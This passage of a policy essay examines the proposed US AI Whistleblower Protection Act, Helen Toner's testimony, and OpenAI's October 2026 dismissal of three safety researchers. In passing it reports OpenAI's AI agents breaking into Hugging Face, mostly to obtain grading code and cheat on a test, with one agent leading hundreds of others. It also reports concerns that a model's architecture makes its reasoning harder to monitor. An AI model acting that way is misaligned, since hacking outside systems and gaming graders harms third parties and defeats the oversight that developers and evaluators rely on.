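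They would also extend protection to outside researchers who test models under a written agreement. The developer does not pay many of these researchers, so the bill would not stop it from cutting off their access after an unwelcome report. Grassley has dealt with a similar problem in the whistleblower provision he co-wrote for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report shareholder fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary rather than the public company itself. Grassley objected, and Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

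Three of the same four authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the ban on waivers comes too late, because it helps only people who have already spoken, not those who stayed silent because of an unenforceable contract. They prefer the approach of SEC Rule 21F-17, which makes it an offence just to impose a silencing agreement. One case under that rule led to an $18 million penalty. LawAI had suggested that declaring such agreements unenforceable might be less controversial than prohibiting them. Doing so may make the bill easier to pass, but it would leave in place the kind of threat that kept OpenAI's former employees quiet.

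The bill does not mention equity either. A court could treat the cancellation of vested equity, or exclusion from a tender offer, as discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". But it could also decide that the value of shares in a private company is too speculative to compensate. The article in Tech Policy Press proposes adding a single sentence to the bill that names equity clawbacks as retaliation, which seems an easy way to avoid years of litigation over the threat Kokotajlo faced.

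Gitau and colleagues propose adding fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $50 million per violation, far more than one engineer's back pay. They also want explicit protection for employees whose visas depend on their employer, and for people who go public after other channels have failed. Bullock and Arnold defend limiting the danger provision to reports made inside the company or to the government, because a broader law might let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors.

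### The bill's progress in Congress

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, also lists the Democrat Elissa Slotkin as a sponsor. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

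In June 2025, 22 organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Encode AI, urged the chair of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee to support the bill. The HELP Committee has jurisdiction over the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, so Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, does not control whether it gets a committee vote. Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792* showed in June 2026 that only one of the HELP Committee's 23 members had cosponsored the bill and that it had not moved since its referral.

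That month Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Tech Policy Press reported that the amendment would extend protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. There is no known report that Congress adopted the amendment.

A rival proposal would do less for employees who report dangers. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad federal framework for AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, it would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. The summary does not mention dangers that break no law. But the draft would require large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the engineer's company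 had promised the skipped test in its framework, she would have a federal violation to report.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target AI model development. This could put SB 53's employee protections at risk, while general whistleblower laws would remain in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as extending leading state rules against retaliation nationwide. That description fits the draft's wider geographical reach better than the range of reports in Obernolte's summary.

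Sources available by early December 2026 record no vote on S. 1792. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

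## Where Toner, the companies and the critics disagree

### Can employees report dangers without exposing trade secrets?

Toner and John Villasenor, her fellow witness in May 2025, both think companies can disclose some safety information without harm. But Villasenor expects many transparency obligations to involve trade secrets, while Toner sees little overlap between the two.

Villasenor has good reason to be cautious. The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret, so one careless disclosure can destroy its value, and no court order can make a competitor forget what it has learned. An employee alarmed about a danger may also misjudge which details a rival could use.

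In her April 2026 testimony, Toner asks Congress to weigh how sensitive a disclosure is against its benefit and the security of the place that will hold it. She contrasts a classified government system with a public website. She also accepts that a model's architecture (its basic design), training recipe and full datasets are more sensitive than its test results.

That distinction was hard to draw in the September 2026 controversy over OpenAI's Astra model. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported concerns that Astra would be harder to monitor. Eight days later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed the effect on oversight of technical changes to Astra, including "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth".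 These are features of the model's architecture, so explaining the possible danger could also mean disclosing a possible trade secret.

The result and the technique were still separable to some extent. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, and two co-authors point out that OpenAI's own paper on Astra describes it as harder to monitor (Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). OpenAI could evidently disclose that result without giving away the technique, and so could an employee. Villasenor's caution applies better to an employee who wanted OpenAI to abandon a particular design choice, because she would have to explain how that choice caused the problem.

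Real reports would show how often employees need to include secret technical detail to explain their concerns. A government office that received AI safety reports could count how many contained such detail and how many later leaked, but the federal bill would not create that office.

### Monitoring staff for theft

Toner's security proposals also complicate her position. Her third recommendation in April 2026 was that Congress consider removing legal barriers to "intensive personnel vetting and monitoring" at AI companies. She said state employment law may discourage these practices, which she called essential to any serious effort against insider threats.

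The case for monitoring is strong. Toner explains that researchers often carry valuable techniques in their heads when they change employers. Linwei Ding stole from Google in 2022 and 2023, while he still worked there. A company that cannot check who is copying what has little chance of stopping a similar theft.

An employee preparing to report a danger may look much like someone stealing company information, because she opens test results outside her usual work, saves copies and contacts someone outside the company. Even if she reports anonymously, her employer may be able to identify her from a log of who opened the relevant document. The signatories of the June 2024 letter wanted a reporting process whose anonymity employees could verify, and extensive monitoring would make that much harder to provide.

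Toner warns against "anti-immigrant measures" and asks for careful targeting, but she proposes no safeguard for whistleblowers and does not discuss whether monitoring might deter them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill only part of this gap, because it would forbid a company to punish an employee for a protected report but not to search its logs for the person who made it. The company could then dismiss her and say it was for mishandling information.

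The two aims are compatible if the law limits what companies may do with the records. Congress could let companies look for large file transfers but forbid them to use the same data to identify the source of a protected report. Logs might help an honest whistleblower prove that she copied only the relevant results and sent them only to a senator. Toner provides no evidence on how monitoring affects reporting. Anonymous staff surveys before and after a company introduced monitoring would be a reasonable test.

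### Do company reporting channels work?

Companies have good reasons to want employees to raise concerns internally first. Their engineers can check a worrying result quickly, with all the relevant data, and no secret has to leave the company. Koch partly agrees, and told Transformer in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that well-structured internal systems reduce misconduct and detect risks early. Executives also fear giving staff "carte blanche to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing", as the article puts it.

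In late 2025 the three leading developers differed in how much they had disclosed about their internal channels:

| Company | Published policy, late 2025 | Figures on use and outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024 | No commitment to publish them |
| Anthropic | About to publish one | Unclear whether the policy would promise them |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company Alphabet did not answer questions about publishing one | None known |

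These positions may have changed since, particularly Anthropic's. OpenAI published its policy three months after insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied that they did. Transformer found that the policy gave little detail about specific protections. Reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute over them. Most staff could lose their jobs at short notice, along with valuable future payouts.

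Koch wants companies to publish statistics on how often employees use their reporting channels and how the company resolves each case. These figures would be more useful than the text of a policy, but a low number of reports could mean either that little was wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. It would help to know how many employees who made reports still worked at the company a year later.

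The other evidence is suggestive. In the Transformer article, a journalist who covered Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance writes that almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with had tried an official channel before approaching the media. His sample is biased, because people whose employers fix the problem have little reason to call a journalist. Koch also said that an AI company he did not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

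Individual cases are hard to interpret from outside. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even her former colleagues may not be able to tell which account is right.

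### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face by its AI agents. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and let them examine internal records. Korbak was their technical point of contact.

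Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

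Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the company gave a different reason in her case, that she had accessed an executive's email.

The three gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they made public on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so the company was developing its policies as it went, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning monitorable. He had discussed it with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed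 and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. The three also denied being the source of The Information's article on Astra.

OpenAI rejected the three researchers' explanation. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company did not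 dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping outside safety auditors inside OpenAI. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI refers to clear policies, while the researchers say they acted within "the working norms of the time". Both accounts could be right if staff routinely shared information in ways the written rules forbade. Suddenly enforcing those rules might be unfair, but it would be retaliation only if OpenAI did so because of what these employees had reported.

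The evidence about motive is mixed. The dismissals came about five weeks after METR published a report showing that the attack was larger and more serious than OpenAI had first said. If Korbak and Balesni have described their exit conversations accurately, contact with safety organisations was at least part of the reason. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about slowing frontier AI development, and neither side suggests that the company dismissed anyone for it. Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than helping an outside investigator, though, and it need not involve confidential information.

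Koch and his co-authors go further than this evidence allows when they write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. That resembles Korbak's account, but it does not fit Wang's, and OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR. The investigation's findings, the policies in force that summer and Korbak's messages to METR would probably settle the question. OpenAI could release much of this with the secrets removed.

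By their own account, Balesni had access to the company's leaders and Wang promptly reported her own mistake, yet both lost their jobs. If Wang's account is accurate, other employees have a reason to conceal similar mistakes. But the letter does not mention any use of OpenAI's formal whistleblowing channel before the dismissals, so the case cannot show whether that channel works.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Their letter could put political pressure on him, but it gave employees no new legal rights.

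### Whom should employees be able to tell?

Protecting only reports made to officials or inside the company has clear advantages. Government agencies can keep information secure and have legal powers to act on it. Journalists owe the company no confidentiality, and nobody can withdraw a secret once a newspaper has printed it.

The best argument for including outside evaluators is that they may understand a report better than an official would. OpenAI first indicated that its agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to cheat, and that most of those involved in the hack were trying to get the grading software's source code. They also found that one agent had led the attack and about 700 others had followed. Few government offices could have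 worked this out quickly.

In her testimony, Toner supports giving sensitive information to third-party auditors. But the bill she endorses does not list evaluators among the people an employee may tell, and she does not ask Congress to add them.

If the bill had been law in October 2026, Korbak would have had an arguable claim at best. The bill protects reports to someone who works for the employer and can investigate the problem. Korbak could have argued that METR fitted this description because OpenAI had asked it to investigate. OpenAI could have replied that it involved METR because METR was independent. Korbak would also have had to show that his messages reported a violation or a substantial and specific danger, rather than answered routine technical questions.

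In September, Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested. If an employee reasonably believed that OpenAI was withholding evidence of a serious danger, the bill would protect her for telling the senator but might not protect her for telling METR, which lacked the evidence and had experts ready to use it.

The bill would be more likely to protect Balesni's conversations with executives, because the executives could act on his concerns. It probably wouldn't cover his contacts outside OpenAI. He would also have to show that the loss of readable AI reasoning was a specific danger, even though it weakens a safeguard and does no direct harm. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that conventional legal categories such as public health might not clearly cover unfamiliar AI risks.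 Based on the public facts, Wang would have the weakest claim, because opening an email is not a report of danger and the letter identifies no earlier report by her that might have led to her dismissal.

Congress could help people in Korbak's position with a modest amendment protecting employees who give evidence of a danger to an evaluator that their company has engaged under a confidentiality agreement. Companies could object that this would let any employee override the agreed limits on an evaluator's access. Limiting the protection to information showing either that there is a serious danger or that the company has misled the evaluator would address much of that objection.

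### Jacob Coxon and speaking to the public

Extending protection to public statements is a larger step. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted employees to be able to publish confidential information as a last resort, but the federal bill would not protect employees who did so.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and criticised both companies in a series of posts on X, writing that they were "gambling with our lives". He told NPR that AI systems were improving very quickly and that nobody yet knew how to control them safely. Lawmakers from both parties and many researchers responded, and some of the researchers disagreed with him.

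As NPR describes them, Coxon's posts gave his opinion of the industry and did not reveal internal documents, so he needed a different protection from the one Korbak would have needed. The main legal threat to a former employee who gives only opinions is a nondisparagement clause. Both companies had said they would stop using such clauses in their standard agreements, but if a company started using them again, the bill would not protect posts like Coxon's.

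His case shows that a former employee can get Congress's attention without disclosing secrets, but readers could not check his warning against evidence from inside Anthropic. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* similarly criticised the 2024 signatories for calling OpenAI reckless while offering few details. That was a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but the signatories were objecting to confidentiality agreements that kept them from giving those details.

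Toner does not appear to have commented in the press on the October dismissals, though she may have done so elsewhere. It is unclear whether she has commented on Coxon's resignation. In her April testimony, which came before both events, she did not say whether employees should ever have legal protection for taking confidential information to the public.

The case for protecting employees who go public would be much weaker if officials and evaluators could show that they investigated serious warnings promptly and that the people who sent them kept their jobs.
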